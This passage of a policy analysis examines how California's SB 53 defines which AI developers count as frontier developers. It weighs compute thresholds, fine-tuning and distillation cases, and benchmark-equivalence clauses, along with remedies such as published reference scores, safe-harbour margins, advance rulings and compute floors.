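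A developer can usually tell from its own plans whether it is covered. Mistakes also have less serious consequences than under SB 1047, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Developers have to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it, not before training. While the bill was in progress, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded models below the compute threshold.

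Even so, Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, found cases in which a company might not know whether the law covers it. Many companies fine-tune open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The law seems to count the compute used to train the original model, but Alibaba, for example, hasn't disclosed that figure for its Qwen models.

Suppose a company estimates that a downloaded model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and adds 10^24 of its own. The total is 6.1 × 10^25, well below the threshold. But Epoch AI's estimates of undisclosed compute were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the company's estimate is too low by that factor, the true total is 1.3 × 10^26 and the company has trained a frontier model.

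Counting all the compute could also bring in companies that legislators never had in mind. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. But if the compute used to train the original model doesn't count, companies could build near-frontier products on open-weight models and avoid the law. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

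Distillation raises a similar question. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and uses it to teach a smaller one that takes 2 × 10^25. Neither model crosses the threshold alone, but together they take 1.1 × 10^26. Curl thinks officials may have to include the larger model's compute, but admits that this would blur the line between one model and another.

These problems are more manageable than estimating S*, which no developer could disclose because it is the score of a model that nobody trained. Alibaba presumably knows how much compute it used for Qwen and could disclose it. Legislators can decide whether a teacher model's compute counts.

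A compute rule provides this certainty but misses efficient models. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The AI Alliance called FLOP counts an outdated metric when it opposed New York's RAISE Act, which also relies on compute.

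### Reviewing SB 53's definitions

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. Curl writes that the department can itself update the definition of a frontier model, but the statute only allows it to make recommendations to the Legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered.

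The department has to consider stakeholders' views and similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. Three further criteria concern the definitions themselves:

- whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it
- how complicated it is to determine coverage
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

The equivalence clause would have done badly on all three. It required developers to make two forecasts before training, along with several disputed choices about how to make them. An outsider couldn't easily check a forecast based on the developer's private trials. But the review is also meant to make the definitions "accurately reflect technological developments", and a fixed compute threshold does that less well as training becomes more efficient.

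The first review is due by January 1, 2027. The department stopped accepting public comments for it on June 1, 2026. As of August 2026, the state's online listing, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed.

In November 2026, Newsom released expert recommendations that would require independent safety testing throughout training and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If legislators adopt the recommendations, developers will again need to know before training whether the law covers them.

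### Possible remedies

A legislature that still wanted an equivalence clause could make it more predictable in several ways.

**Published reference scores.** An agency could estimate the threshold model's score, S*, and publish it, for example as 56% on GPQA Diamond with a particular harness. Developers would then not have to estimate S* themselves, or work out which threshold model the law means and which month's methods it uses. They would still have to forecast their own models' scores. The agency's estimate could be as wrong as anyone else's, but every developer would work from the same figure. If the estimate were 6 points too high, and scores rose 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, models with an effective compute of up to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP would not be covered. Companies would also have good reason to lobby for a high figure, and nobody could prove it wrong.

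**A named set of benchmarks** settles which tests count and, if the law also says how to combine them, a model's overall score. It achieves little alone because S* is still unknown. Even with GPQA Diamond as the only test, the result for DeepSeek-V3 depended on the choice of threshold model. The main drawback is that the set needs upkeep, as tests leak or prove faulty.

The law could include a safe-harbour margin, promising not to penalize a developer whose documented forecast was well below the cut-off, even if the finished model turned out to be above it. This limits the consequences of a wrong forecast, though it doesn't remove any of the unknowns. A wider margin makes it less likely that a model forecast to qualify will finish above the cut-off. Suppose a developer's forecasts of its own score have a standard error of 4 points. A model forecast to finish 5 points below a published cut-off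 has about an 11% chance of finishing above it, and one forecast to finish 8 points below has about a 2% chance.

With an 8-point margin, few protected models would exceed the cut-off. But developers within 8 points of it might comply to be safe, and on GPQA Diamond that range would include models with as little as a fifth of the effective compute at the cut-off. With a narrower margin, developers would train more models above the cut-off without the precautions required before training. With either margin, developers would have an incentive to make low forecasts, so they should have to file them before training starts. Legislators could add a correction period for honest mistakes about coverage, like the one SB 1047 offered for the exemption. This would have little downside, and the developer would still have to comply once it found the mistake.

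A developer could describe its planned run to an agency and get a binding advance ruling, much as taxpayers can ask the US Internal Revenue Service how it will treat a transaction. The ruling would remove the legal uncertainty for that developer, even if the agency's forecast is wrong. Offering such rulings would also help the law survive a vagueness challenge, because courts applying *Hoffman Estates* give weight to whether a business can ask officials for clarification.

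The agency would need expert staff and access to confidential training plans, and its answer would apply only while the plan stayed the same. A developer that later added a long stage of reinforcement learning would have to ask again. Waiting could also be expensive. If a $70 million run takes 90 days, the chips cost nearly $800,000 a day, so a 60-day wait with idle chips would cost about $47 million. But most developers would presumably apply while still preparing the run, and only a small number of companies would need to apply.

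If a law followed the EU's approach to models below its compute threshold, a developer would be covered only after officials designated its model. The developer would no longer have to guess whether it was covered, and officials could measure the finished model instead of forecasting its score. They would still need S*, unless they compared the model with existing ones as the Commission does. However, no requirements could apply before training, and few might apply before release. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

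A compute floor could limit the clause to models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Developers below the floor would know they weren't covered, and those above 10^26 FLOP would know they were, so only developers in between would have to compare scores. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP suggests that this group would be small. A floor would also help companies that rent out chips. A cluster at SB 1047's minimum size needs about 28 hours at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, so its operator could ignore customers who used less compute than that.

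A floor excludes the most efficient models, however capable they are. DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be outside the law on every reading. Lowering the floor to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would return DeepSeek to the uncertain range, along with any other developer able to spend about $2 million on chips. If the compute needed to match the threshold model fell to a third each year, typical developers could match it with less than 10^25 FLOP after about two years, so legislators would also have to lower the floor to keep covering them.
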